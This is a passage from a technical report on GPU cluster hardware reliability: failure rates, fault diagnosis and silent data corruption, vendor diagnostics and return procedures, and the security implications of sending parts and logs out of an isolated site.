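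ByteDance's pool of standby machines points to a similar rate. Wan and colleagues set its size from the historical daily failure rate of individual machines, so that the pool is large enough 99% of the time. They keep two standbys for a job on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. A failure rate of about 0.12% of machines a day, or 3.6% a month, fits all four sizes. The machines in that test had 16 GPUs each, so the rate may not apply exactly to the usual eight-GPU server.

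Meta's 32,000-GPU job had about 5.5 hardware-related interruptions a month for every 100 servers. The three figures are close enough to suggest that a server has a hardware problem about once every two to four years. It is still unclear how many of those problems end with a part being sent off site, because an operator can record a hardware failure and clear it with a reset.

### Which parts fail

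Cui and colleagues count the GPUs in Delta that had serious memory faults, but not the ones that its operators replaced. Six GPUs had double-bit errors, which corrupt two bits at once and which the memory cannot correct. Four had failures in row remapping, which switches to a spare memory row, and four had uncontained errors. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced the GPUs in the first two groups. If no GPU appears twice and the operators replaced all of them, they replaced 14 of the 848 GPUs because of bad memory in 28 months, or about 0.7% a year.

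That figure leaves out GPUs with other defects. It is also an average over the whole period, and most of the memory faults appeared while staff were still testing the machine. A new site should therefore expect an early wave of replacements, possibly before it puts anything secret on the hardware.

For other components, the evidence covers failures, not replacements. Lablup reproduces a list from Minder, a fault-detection system that ByteDance uses on clusters of about 1,500 servers. GPU memory errors account for 38.9% of failures on that list. The next most common hardware faults are slow PCIe links (6.6%) and network cards that disappear from their servers (5.7%). GPUs that disappear account for 2.0%, faults in NVLink (the direct connection between GPUs in a server) for 1.7%, and optical cables for 0.9%.

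Lablup's own failures were quite different. Of the 17, 5 were NVLink faults, the largest named group, and only 2 were memory errors. The sample is small, and the company identified them mainly from Xid codes, which do not cover network cards or optical cables. A site that planned its spares from Xid codes alone would order too few network parts.

Optical parts made up about a fifth of the hardware failures in the TeleChat training record, but less than 1% of Minder's list. Different equipment may explain some of the gap. The method also matters, because Minder detects faults from inside the server, while many optical modules are in switches at the other end of the cable.

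Drives rarely appear in records of failed jobs. Wan and colleagues list 47 disk faults among some 55,000 incidents in three months, or 0.1%. The share was 4.4% in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Neither figure is a failure rate for drives, since a job can often continue after losing a drive.

Liquid cooling adds new parts and new ways to misread a fault. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a new server platform by simulating a coolant leak and an overheating GPU at the same time. A leak can easily cause overheating, but the management software treated the two as unrelated and recommended two urgent repairs. In another test, they lowered a temperature threshold in the baseboard management controller to trigger a false alarm, and the software accepted the alarm without checking the actual temperature. At an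 isolated site, such mistakes could cause unnecessary visits to the racks and perhaps the removal of working parts.

### How long repairs take

Published repair times range from minutes to weeks, largely because sources use "repair" to mean different things. Nebius considers recovery complete when a healthy spare has taken the broken server's place, which takes minutes with automation. The broken server may then wait much longer before anyone works on it.

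Cui and colleagues report that a failed server on Delta took an average of 0.3 hours to return to service. Most of that time was spent waiting for running jobs to finish and then rebooting. Some cases took far longer, and one failure of a GPU's system processor, a small control chip, kept a server out of service for 23 hours.

The researchers calculate from the 0.3-hour average that each server was available 99.5% of the time. This assumes that every logged error took a server down. They also report 5,700 lost server-hours, only 0.13% of the total, which implies availability of nearly 99.9%.

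Repair tickets come much closer to measuring how long repairs take in practice. Kulkarni and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, analyzed 72,550 tickets from four years of operating one AI platform, or about 50 a day. They sorted the tickets by how many of four layers were involved: hardware, firmware, management software, and the software that schedules jobs and repairs. Tickets involving only one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while the 528 involving all four took 36.5 days.

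The paper does not give the number of servers, so nobody outside the company can turn 50 tickets a day into a failure rate. It also reports that one pair of subsystems appeared together in 80,493 tickets, which is more than the total number of tickets. The resolution times do not depend on that count, but the discrepancy suggests that the data may contain duplicates.

If tickets that involve several layers take at least as long as the simple ones, the platform had at least 270 tickets open on average. The one-week turnaround in the earlier estimates of spare servers is only slightly longer than the average simple repair on this platform, which belongs to a very large operator and is not isolated, although a week had seemed long enough to allow for the delays of an isolated site. Epoch AI's assumption of one day looks optimistic by comparison.

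Diagnosis can take up much of that time. Wan and colleagues describe a case in which a job hung and the system evicted six machines. Engineers ran stress tests for several days before they found that two had defective GPU cores. The other four were healthy but out of use until the tests ended.

Cui and colleagues also simulated a month-long training job on 800 GPUs and concluded that it would need 20% extra GPUs if each recovery took 40 minutes, or 5% if it took 5 minutes. These figures are much higher than Epoch AI's estimate of under 0.4%, but they assumed a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. If that applies to each GPU, it is about 500 times the rate of interruptions in the Llama 3 run, so the result is a poor basis for sizing a spare pool at a modern training site.

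### Machines that fail repeatedly

In almost every record, a few bad machines cause a large share of the problems. On Delta, leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error lengthens the average time between errors from 67 server-hours to 190. In one case, an uncontained memory error continued for 17 days because nobody monitored for it or reset the GPU.

Lablup's exclusion records cover 224 training sessions over 73 days. Three servers account for most of the exclusions, and operators repeatedly left out at least two of them because they had become slow. The company did not measure the speed of each training step, so staff noticed the slowdown only when they compared whole sessions. Slow servers are awkward to repair because they may produce no error code, and a vendor is likely to want evidence of a defect before it accepts a return.

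Restarting the job often fails to get around a persistent fault. Lablup's software retried failed sessions automatically, usually about every 11 minutes. Of the 12 chains of retries, totaling 73 attempts, only four ended with a running job. Manual recovery had a lower success rate, 12.5%. Software probably caused some of these failures, but each unsuccessful retry gives staff another reason to suspect the hardware and pull a server for testing.

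Most of this evidence concerns faults that returned before anybody replaced a part, and there is less evidence about failures after a repair. The BlueLM team found that repaired machines were more likely than others to fail again, but gave no rate. At an isolated site, an unsuccessful repair means removing another part and inspecting another replacement. If technicians first removed the wrong part, they unnecessarily took out a working component that may hold data.

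### Why GPU memory can look both reliable and unreliable

Cui and colleagues conclude that GPU memory is more than 30 times as reliable as other GPU hardware. But in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, GPU memory (HBM) caused more interruptions than anything else, at 23% of the total. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the two sources count faults.

On Delta, Cui and colleagues compared 162 memory events (double-bit errors, row remappings and failed remappings) with 5,282 errors elsewhere in the GPU (in NVLink, the system processor, the power-management link and the connection to the server's internal bus). They left out uncontained memory errors because a few GPUs caused nearly all of them. With every memory error included, the result reverses, and memory appears about seven times less reliable than the other hardware. Leaving out the worst GPUs makes sense for describing a typical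 one, but cluster operators have to repair the worst ones too.

Counting errors also gives a different answer from counting failed jobs. NVLink accounts for more than half of the 5,282 errors, but only 35 jobs on Delta ran into an NVLink error, and 12 of those finished normally. Measured by failed jobs, and still without the uncontained errors, other hardware did about 5.5 times as much damage as memory: 116 failed jobs against 21. Uncontained errors add another 514 failed jobs to the memory side, which puts memory well ahead, as in Meta's table. (A job that met two kinds of error may count twice.)

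The workloads differ too. About 70% of jobs on Delta used a single GPU, so a bad link between GPUs often did no harm. The A100s were busy about 51% of the time and the A40s about 40%. Only the A100s, roughly half the GPUs in the comparison, have HBM. A large training job uses every GPU and most of each GPU's memory for weeks, so far fewer faults are harmless.

Newer GPUs also have more memory that can fail. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of HBM had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 gigabytes. If errors rose only in proportion to capacity, the H100s would have had 2.4 times as many.

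Memory faults can also be recorded under other labels. GPU memory errors make up 38.9% of failures on ByteDance's Minder list but only 0.3% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded across the same company's training platform. Wan and colleagues sorted incidents by symptom, and their largest category, at 36%, is "CUDA error", a general failure in the software that runs on the GPU. Damaged memory can cause CUDA errors, so that category probably includes some memory faults.

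A GPU can remain in use after a memory error, so a high error rate does not mean an equally high rate of removals. On Delta, remapping succeeded after about half of the double-bit errors. Including cases where the GPU confined the damage to one program, it stayed usable 70.6% of the time, although that percentage comes from only 32 errors. The GPUs in older supercomputers such as Titan lacked these protections. A double-bit error on GPUs of that generation stopped the job and forced a reset, so their failure history is a weak guide to how current GPUs behave.

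Failed remappings are a better indicator of future returns, because they can qualify a GPU for replacement under NVIDIA's policy. Delta's operators watch for them and replace GPUs that have them repeatedly. Delta's 320 H100s were busy only about 20% of the time, but early results include ten double-bit errors and five failed remappings, with no successful ones. Cui and colleagues call this unusual and a possible sign of memory problems.

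## Tests that find the faulty part

Technicians can't replace a faulty part until someone finds it among tens of thousands of identical ones. Synchronous training makes this difficult because one stalled GPU soon stalls all the others. The job then reports that a collective, an operation in which a group of GPUs exchange data, has timed out. The GPU that reports the timeout may be healthy and waiting for another GPU. *SCOUT* cites ByteDance's experience that engineers took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to locate a faulty machine by hand.

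### Tracing a stalled job to one server

Meta's tool, described by Salpekar and colleagues, gathers records of recent collectives from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool works back to the cause in two stages:

1. It builds a graph of collectives in which an arrow leads from each stalled collective to the one it is waiting for. A collective with no outgoing arrow is a place where the whole job is blocked.
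2. For each blocked collective, it builds a second graph, this time of GPUs. The records show whether a GPU never joined the collective or joined and then made no progress. The GPUs at the ends of these arrows are the ones holding up the job.

Suppose GPU A is waiting for GPU B, and B is stuck in another collective with GPU C, which has crashed. The chain of waits runs from A to B to C, so C's server is the suspect even if A reported the timeout.

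The tool uses a different calculation for slow jobs. The last GPU to join a collective spends the least time in it, because the other GPUs are already waiting. The tool therefore adds up each GPU's time in collectives and flags those with unusually low totals. A full analysis takes under 5 seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs.

The team tested the tool by injecting about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, using dozens of jobs that each ran on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 2.2%, it gave a short list that included the faulty server, usually because the records did not show whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. At that rate, even if all of the estimated 29 to 80 daily interruptions at 100,000 GPUs were hangs, fewer than two a day would leave technicians with several servers to check. But the team chose the failures itself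 and gives no accuracy figure for slowdowns, so real faults may be harder to locate.

Other companies have built similar tools. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes one that looks for the first collective to stall. It also describes a case in which the training software's error logs were not enough to identify a failed network card. *Mycroft* (2025) reports finding the responsible GPUs within 20 seconds in 60% of cases. Because of the 20-second limit, that figure is not directly comparable with Meta's 97.8%.

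*CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares diagnosis times before and after Ant Group adopted the paper's diagnostic tool on clusters of up to 4,000 GPUs. The average time to diagnose a hang fell from 47 hours to 6 minutes, but the 47-hour average comes from only four cases. In a separate three-month record from a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, about 32 hangs and slowdowns took 70 hours to diagnose in total, or roughly two hours each. The tool still saves a lot of time, but probably much less than the first comparison suggests.

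In a one-year breakdown of causes, hardware faults accounted for only 29.3% of hangs. Another 58.9% occurred because GPUs in the same group were attempting different operations, which is usually a software problem. Finding the GPU where a job stalled therefore does not show that the GPU is broken.

### Silent data corruption

All these tools rely on a GPU stopping or slowing down, so they miss silent data corruption, in which a GPU delivers a wrong number on time. At the end of each training step, the GPUs add their gradients together, which spreads the error to every copy of the model and hides where it came from. Recent checkpoints may contain the error too, so engineers have to find both the faulty GPU and a checkpoint without the error.

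Engineers traced 37 numerical interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and used diagnostic tools to identify it as the source.

Meta also developed a test that repeats the same training on a single server and compares the results. Ordinary training is not exactly repeatable because GPU software may add numbers in a different order or choose a different algorithm each time, which changes the rounding. The test removes these variations by using the same data at each step, turning off some optimizations and forcing the software to use fixed algorithms. Runs on healthy hardware then produce identical checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs may be faulty.

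Salpekar and colleagues do not report how many faulty servers this test catches or misses. A rerun on an otherwise idle server may not reproduce the conditions that caused the original error. *SCOUT* cites *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as finding that some defective GPUs fail only on particular training inputs.

Google avoids this problem by repeating the suspicious step within the training job. Its system compares checksums, short numerical fingerprints of intermediate results, from each chip. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 steps overall. The other 94% were false alarms, but they required only a repeated step, and nobody had to remove a part.

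*SCOUT* has several GPUs run the same work with the same inputs and flags any GPU whose result differs from the majority. This takes at least three GPUs, because a mismatch between two doesn't show which is wrong. In one set of tests, the method located all 344 injected numerical errors and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. The tests imitated faults in software on at most 16 GPUs, so they are weak evidence of the method's accuracy in a large cluster.

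*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in production at ByteDance that looks for signs of corruption with a lightweight check, then confirms them with a stricter one. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86%. At that rate, it would find about one corrupting GPU a day in a cluster of 100,000. Scaled to the same cluster size, Meta's seven servers amount to only one every three or four days, perhaps because Meta noticed the problem only when it disrupted training. Neither rate includes undetected faulty GPUs.

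### What an undetected fault does to a model

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) measured the damage that one corrupting GPU can do. They first simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns, and kept only those that the chip's own protections would miss.

They then reproduced those errors while training two small language models, GPT-2 versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They completed 7,664 training runs, each on 16 H100s with one GPU made to produce the errors. The runs varied in how often the defect corrupted a training step, when it began and the number format used. FP16 and BF16 store each number in 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8.

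The researchers judged each model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and counted a change of up to 1% as normal variation. By that standard, 57% to 76% of runs were unharmed. The table shows results for the smaller model, with the unharmed share calculated from the other two shares.

| Number format | Unharmed | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
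| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues consider FP8 the most resilient format because perplexity varied least among its surviving runs, even though FP8 runs crashed most often. Crashes waste training time, but engineers also learn from them that something is wrong. A faulty GPU in an FP16 run is more likely to stay in the cluster and damage the model unnoticed.

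Defects that corrupted up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but damage appeared when they corrupted 5% or more. When a defect affected every step of an FP16 run, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, but the worst 5% of those runs had perplexities of about 192 or higher.

Training loss, the error measure that operators normally watch, did not reveal all of the harm. In some runs it spiked and then recovered or kept getting worse. In others it rose gradually, or looked normal while the model's weights drifted away from those of a healthy run. A standard safeguard skips an update when the loss is not a valid number. This prevented many crashes but could not catch errors that produced plausible numbers. Some of the larger models with near-normal perplexity also scored lower on two language-comprehension tests.

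These percentages depend on the fault rates the researchers chose to test, so they are not the odds that a real defect will be harmless. One bad GPU in 16 is also a far larger share than one in 100,000. Averaging across more GPUs dilutes some errors, but others spread through the model's calculations before any averaging. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, instead used real defective servers that a cloud platform had withdrawn from production. These faults are more realistic, but researchers cannot adjust them or easily reproduce them elsewhere.

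### The vendor's tests

Once staff have narrowed a fault to one server, they use the vendor's tests to decide which part, if any, is broken. They usually start with NVIDIA's error codes, called Xids. If a double-bit memory error (Xid 48) is followed by a code for row remapping, NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) recommends draining the server and resetting the GPU. Otherwise, it recommends further diagnostics. For an NVLink error (Xid 74), the message details indicate whether to check for a loose connection or suspect the hardware.

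Operators then run general health checks with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Dell's *PowerEdge* guide to the software describes four levels of test, and the longest takes about an hour and a half. The guide warns that even the longest test can miss faults that appear only under a particular workload or after a long time. *GUARD*, a paper on finding slow servers, says that stress tests and network tests mostly check whether hardware works correctly, and often miss parts that have only become slow.

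The Field Diagnostic, which NVIDIA calls the authoritative check of a GPU's health, is the most important test for returns. According to NVIDIA's 2023 return guide, it checks the GPU's arithmetic units, data transfers to and from the GPU, and all the memory that programs can use. NVIDIA treats a pass as a sign that the hardware is good and the problem may lie in software. An operator who still suspects the GPU has to show that the failure follows it from one machine to another. This could be difficult if the GPU corrupts data only on certain inputs, so a site might be left with a GPU that it no longer trusts but cannot easily return.

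#### When failing memory qualifies for return

In *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, Roark explains to customers of the cloud company Crusoe how a GPU swaps a bad memory row for a spare. After an uncorrectable error, the driver immediately stops programs from using the affected area of memory. The GPU records the error in a small permanent memory on its board and makes the swap at the next restart. Crusoe says the swap requires a full power cycle of the server, but NVIDIA's guidelines also allow a GPU reset.

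Under NVIDIA's return policy, the GPU sets a failure flag if an uncorrectable error occurs in any of these situations:

- The same memory bank already has eight remapped rows.
- The GPU has already remapped that particular row.
- The GPU has already made 512 remappings in total.

The Field Diagnostic must then confirm the failure. The on-chip cache has separate limits: more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in one bank if it has basic error detection, or more than two if it can also correct errors.

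Some Blackwell GPUs switch to a spare memory channel when one bank needs a third row remapping, and the GPU stays in its server. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, the driver logs Xid 160 when it has scheduled the repair, which takes effect after a reboot. The same method can replace a failing section of cache. If no spare channel is available, the GPU keeps remapping rows until it reaches one of the limits above.

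On certain Hopper GPUs, the diagnostic run before a return can also repair a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the chip to turn it off permanently. The GPU can then go back into service. NVIDIA says in an advisory that it introduced this repair partly to reduce unnecessary returns. The repair changes the measurements used in attestation, a check that a GPU's hardware and firmware match an approved configuration. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognize the change, so the check fails, and a legitimate repair can look like tampering to a secure site until it updates its driver.

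### Parts returned with no fault found

Some parts fail at the customer's site but pass every test at the vendor's. Exxact's *No Trouble Found RMA*, a support article from a company that sells GPU servers, counts 135 returns that ended this way. Exxact does not give its total number of returns, so the rate is unknown. Some failures depended on the customer's own workload, cables or power supply, and others came from software or settings. In some cases, reseating or transporting the part had apparently cleared the fault before Exxact could test it.

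When a returned part is not broken or the fault lies elsewhere, Exxact most often sends the part back unchanged, and some customers later return the same system again. An ordinary customer loses time and pays for shipping. For an isolated site, the return means two avoidable transfers. A part that may hold data leaves the site, and then either a replacement or the same part, now handled by outsiders, comes in.

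Outdated test software can cause the same problem. An article in Dell's *PowerEdge* support pages describes servers with a type of H100 that keeps some NVLink connections in reserve. DCGM versions 3.1.3.1 and earlier reported these inactive links as failures. Dell tells customers to install version 3.1.6 or later and not to replace any hardware. Isolated sites are especially prone to such errors because they may update their software less often.

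False alarms also matter more when real defects are rare. At the rate seen in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 22 servers with numerical faults in ten weeks. If the operator tested every server once in that time and the test wrongly flagged one healthy server in 500, it would flag 25 healthy servers, more than the number of faulty ones. Retesting flagged servers, ideally with the workload that failed, would clear many of the healthy ones before anything left the building. The swap tests that NVIDIA recommends serve the same purpose, and a site can do them with its own parts.

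### Diagnosis without an outside connection

Most of these tests can run inside an isolated site, although much of the software has to come from outside.

| Tool | Can it run offline? | What the site needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing tools such as Meta's | Yes | Software, unless its own engineers can write it |
| Deterministic reruns | Yes | Training software that gives repeatable results |
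| Error codes and memory flags | Yes | Driver updates and current guidance on codes |
| DCGM | Yes, once installed | Installation files and updates |
| Field Diagnostic | Yes | The right version for each GPU, and the vendor's instructions |
| Approval of a return | No | A decision from the vendor |

Meta's tool keeps its data in the servers' memory and Google's replay runs within its training system, so neither method inherently needs an outside connection. But both companies have engineers who can maintain such software. *SCOUT* is open source, so a site could inspect the code and bring it in, but the site would still have to adapt the software as its training systems changed.

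Dell tells users to download DCGM from NVIDIA's online repository and recommends always using the latest version. An isolated site would have to copy each update onto its network by hand. Users must accept NVIDIA's license terms, but Dell's instructions do not mention an online license check.

Staff start the Field Diagnostic with a command on the server, and according to NVIDIA's *HW Field Diag* (2023), it normally tests every GPU in the machine. Getting the program onto the server is harder. For one server platform, Exxact tells staff to download it from the server's manufacturer and load it onto a USB drive, which an isolated site would have to approve as outside equipment. Dell stresses that the version must be current and correct for the GPU, so a site with several generations of hardware would need several versions and regular updates.

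The diagnostic may also require weaker security settings. *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes a small desktop system whose owner could not run the diagnostic because Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software, was on. The hardware fault had also disabled the screen, so the owner could not turn Secure Boot off. Data-center servers usually have remote consoles that avoid the screen problem, but a secure site should still check before buying the hardware whether the diagnostic works with the site's normal protections on.

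It is hardest to manage without outside experts when a fault keeps returning even though the standard tests pass. NVIDIA then asks for step-by-step instructions for reproducing the failure. An isolated site cannot give the vendor's engineers remote access, so its own staff have to reproduce the fault and decide what they can safely disclose. If that does not solve the problem, the site has to let an engineer in, send the part out or retire it.

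## Vendor terms for returns, spares and on-site engineers

A site's contract with the company that sold the hardware largely determines which of those choices it has. NVIDIA sells complete servers under its DGX brand and handles their repairs itself. It also supplies GPUs to server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), NVIDIA helps those makers' customers diagnose a GPU or processor, but the customers must arrange any return through the server maker. NVIDIA's list of support packages (2025) applies this arrangement to GPUs from the H100 to the GB300.

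NVIDIA takes back its own switches, network cards and cables directly. A cluster built from Dell or Lenovo servers with NVIDIA networking therefore has at least two return channels, each with its own paperwork and carriers.

### The return of one failed GPU

NVIDIA documents the DGX route in most detail. For a failed GPU in a DGX H100, it has seven steps:

1. The operator opens a support case, usually through NVIDIA's online portal. NVIDIA promises a first response to the most serious cases within four business hours on its standard contract, or one hour on its "business critical" contract.
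2. Staff run NVIDIA's bug-report script and the Field Diagnostic, then attach both logs.
3. An NVIDIA engineer checks the contract and works through the fault with the customer. NVIDIA starts an RMA only when the engineer has confirmed that the case needs one.
4. NVIDIA approves the return. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the company decides whether to replace a part or the whole system.
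5. NVIDIA ships the replacement by the next business day, usually before it has the old part back. This is called an advance replacement, and it may be new or refurbished.
6. If the repair needs an NVIDIA engineer, the company sends one after the replacement has reached the site.
7. The customer packs the failed part in the packaging that NVIDIA supplied and hands it to the carrier within ten days of the replacement's arrival.

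A customer who misses the ten-day return deadline receives an invoice for the replacement at list price. NVIDIA can extend the deadline or waive the return, but only in writing. Keeping parts without a waiver could also reduce the customer's support, since the terms excuse NVIDIA from obligations that an unreturned part prevents it from meeting.

Ten days is short for a secure site. The period starts when the replacement arrives, so time staff spend inspecting the new part before installing it leaves less time to examine the old one. A site returning ten parts a day could have about 100 failed parts in storage before invoices started to arrive.

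NVIDIA makes the customer responsible for removing data from a part before returning it, and accepts no liability for any data that remains. The customer may be unable to remove the data if the part no longer powers on.

For network equipment without a support contract, NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* describes a one-year warranty on switches, network cards, cables and transceivers (optical modules). Under this warranty, NVIDIA ships a replacement only after it receives the faulty part. Optical modules were the most common named hardware failure in the TeleChat record, so a site that relied on the basic warranty would need a large stock of them. NVIDIA's extended warranty would suit an isolated site better. It includes advance replacement and is aimed at administrators who can otherwise support their own network cards, cables and transceivers.

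### The logs that leave with a support case

A support case sends information out of the building even if no hardware follows. The table lists what vendors commonly ask for.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Bug-report archive | List of devices in the server, system message logs, GPU status |
| Extra GPU data for Blackwell | State of the NVLink connections, internal register values, raw firmware diagnostics |
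| Diagnostic logs | Results from DCGM and the Field Diagnostic |
| Fabric manager logs | Records from the software that manages links between GPUs |
| Management controller data | Readings collected separately from the operating system |
| Description of the job | Application, software framework, version numbers, links to source code if possible |
| Account of the fault | Steps already tried, how often it occurs, how to reproduce it |

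The bug-report script runs with full administrator rights, and NVIDIA recommends running it immediately after the failure. If the script hangs, staff restart the machine, run it again and send both files. NVIDIA warns that a missing log may delay the return. A site that removes sensitive details from its logs will probably face further questions, and possibly a similar delay.

Newer GPUs require more detailed data. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* tells customers on some systems to install NVIDIA firmware tools so that the script can automatically collect a low-level dump from the GPU. Google Cloud warns that without this dump, the report lacks information essential for diagnosis. *Logs for troubleshooting*, from the cloud company Nscale, asks customers to run NVDebug, which collects logs from both the server and its baseboard management controller. NVDebug needs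 the controller's login details, so the instructions put them in a temporary configuration file and delete it afterwards.

None of these lists includes the contents of GPU memory, where the model's weights are. Logs would also be a slow way to steal a large model. Suppose a site sends out ten 10-megabyte archives a day, and an insider replaces all of their contents with stolen data. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes and would take about 110 years to steal this way.

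Much smaller secrets could leave in a single archive. System logs may contain the names of users, machines and projects, and a test case that reproduces a fault may include part of the training code. An encryption key would easily fit in any of these files. Staff can read a text log before releasing it, but raw firmware data is much harder to review.

The DGX terms also allow NVIDIA to exchange customer information with its authorized service providers, so the information may go beyond its first recipient. The terms limit the customer to four designated users who may request technical support. This suits a secure site because only a few people then need permission to send files out.

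Vendors may also ask for more direct access. Under the 2023 DGX terms, the customer agrees to provide remote access to the system when NVIDIA reasonably needs it. The 2025 terms for other makers' servers require remote access only "upon mutual agreement", but they let NVIDIA audit the customer's inventory on site. An isolated site would need to settle both remote access and on-site audits before signing.

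### Which parts customers can replace

NVIDIA's (2025) service manual for the DGX H100 and H200 lists 14 items that customers can obtain and replace themselves. The list omits GPUs but includes power supplies, fans, memory modules, data and boot drives, two kinds of network card and the Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that stores encryption keys.

The recommended tools include a laptop, a USB key with drivers, another with the operating system, and a portable screen and keyboard. A site could keep its own set permanently inside the building so that nobody has to bring them in for each repair.

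For the DGX GB200, NVIDIA lists only power components and cache drives. The difference seems to come from the rack design and not just from newer chips, since NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual*, for a newer Blackwell server, still has chapters on replacing memory, fans, drives and other parts, though none on GPUs.

NVIDIA's DGX terms cancel support if a customer tampers with or removes the original hardware case during a repair. This rule presumably applies only to work outside the manual, since some of NVIDIA's own instructions involve opening the motherboard tray. Both service manuals tell customers to use only replacements that NVIDIA supplied, which rules out buying compatible parts elsewhere to avoid the return process.

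Lenovo lets customers do more of the work themselves. *Hardware replacement procedures*, which covers Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack, reserves ten procedures for trained technicians, including replacing the compute trays, NVLink switch trays and boot drives. Anybody can replace the cache drives, the power supplies and their management controller. But the instructions also allow for a "self-maintainer", a customer who does the work that Lenovo's service staff would otherwise do. This could let an isolated site train its own cleared employees instead of admitting an engineer for every failed GPU.

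### How working chips leave with a failed one

Each GB300 compute tray holds four GPUs and two processors. NVIDIA's *Node Configurations* also lists four high-speed network adapters, a separate network processor and nine drives per tray. Lenovo's list of replaceable parts has no procedure for replacing a single GPU, so when one fails, the whole tray goes back.

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* shows how much work this takes. Staff first remove the drives, which can then stay on site. A technician disconnects the tray, slides it onto a lift and blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes. The technician then fills the cooling channels with nitrogen, attaches a tag with the time and their name, seals the tray in a bag and applies a tamper label. Up to four trays fit on a pallet.

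The customer provides an air compressor, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder, a lift and two coolant containers for the job, so most of the bulky equipment can stay on site between repairs. Lenovo's engineers bring a kit of hoses and gauges, protective equipment and a few hand tools, unless the customer does its own maintenance.

The unit of replacement has a large effect on the number of chips that leave:

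| Unit returned | GPUs in the unit | Working GPUs returned with one failed GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | 0 |
| GB300 compute tray | 4 | 3 |
| Eight-GPU baseboard or complete DGX H100 | 8 | 7 |

Vendors' terms include all three sizes. HPE's, for example, refer separately to GPUs, GPU trays and baseboards with built-in GPUs. If one GPU failed in each of ten GB300 trays, returning the trays would send 40 GPUs off site, 30 of them still working. Those 30 would have been running the same training job until shortly before they were removed, so they matter as much for security as the failed ones.

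### Engineers and spares on site

NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* lists the main services that customers can add to a support contract. The table shows those that affect repairs, along with two other forms of staff support.

| Service | Products | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer within four hours | Selected DGX and network products | Certain regions only |
| Engineer the next business day | Network products (DGX support already includes an engineer) | Staff must finish the diagnosis by 3 p.m. |
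| Replacement part within four hours | Selected DGX and network products | Depends on location |
| Spares on site | DGX | Customer buys and manages them |
| Technical account manager | DGX, network products, some software | Works remotely |
| Site reliability engineer | DGX, network products | Works remotely |

The promised four hours start when the diagnosis is complete. NVIDIA sends an engineer only once the customer has the part, so a site without the right spare has to wait for a delivery first. Setting up on-site service at a new location can take up to eight weeks, so an operator would need to arrange it well before the cluster opens.

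NVIDIA also keeps some discretion over who gets these services. Its 2023 terms offer four-hour replacement only to customers it approves, and say it "may offer" on-site help under standard support. NVIDIA's March 2026 datasheet lists an on-site engineer for field-replaceable units as part of the standard DGX package.

None of these standard options includes a resident repair engineer. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services*, the site reliability engineer trains the customer's staff and advises them remotely. Dell's *Specialty Support Services for Infrastructure* comes closer, providing an appointed expert who does hands-on repairs. An operator that wanted vendor engineers stationed permanently inside an isolated site would probably have to negotiate for them.

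On-site spares do more to speed up repairs, but NVIDIA limits DGX spares to customer-replaceable units, which excludes GPUs. An older list for the DGX A100 includes network cards, drives, memory and power supplies, which would cover many routine repairs.

Lenovo, in contrast, recommends keeping complete spare compute and switch trays on site. It says customers need spares equal to about 2% of their order to support next-business-day repairs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 compute trays and 12,500 switch trays, so it would need about 500 spare compute trays and 250 spare switch trays. The spare compute trays would contain 2,000 GPUs.

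Five hundred compute trays might even be enough for slower repairs. The earlier estimate was that a one-week turnaround would leave 200 to 560 servers out of use at any time. That probably overstates the need, although its failure rates come from older servers with different hardware.

Spares let the site put a tray back into service on the same day, but they don't reduce the number of parts that leave the site, because the failed tray must still go back to the vendor if the site wants a replacement under warranty. The main security benefit of spares is extra time before that return, provided the vendor also extends the deadline.

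### Contracts for keeping failed parts

Media retention lets a customer keep a part that may hold data and still receive a replacement. Vendors usually sell it in two forms, one for drives only and a broader one that also covers other data-bearing components. NVIDIA offers drive retention for DGX systems, and comprehensive retention for DGX systems and network switches.

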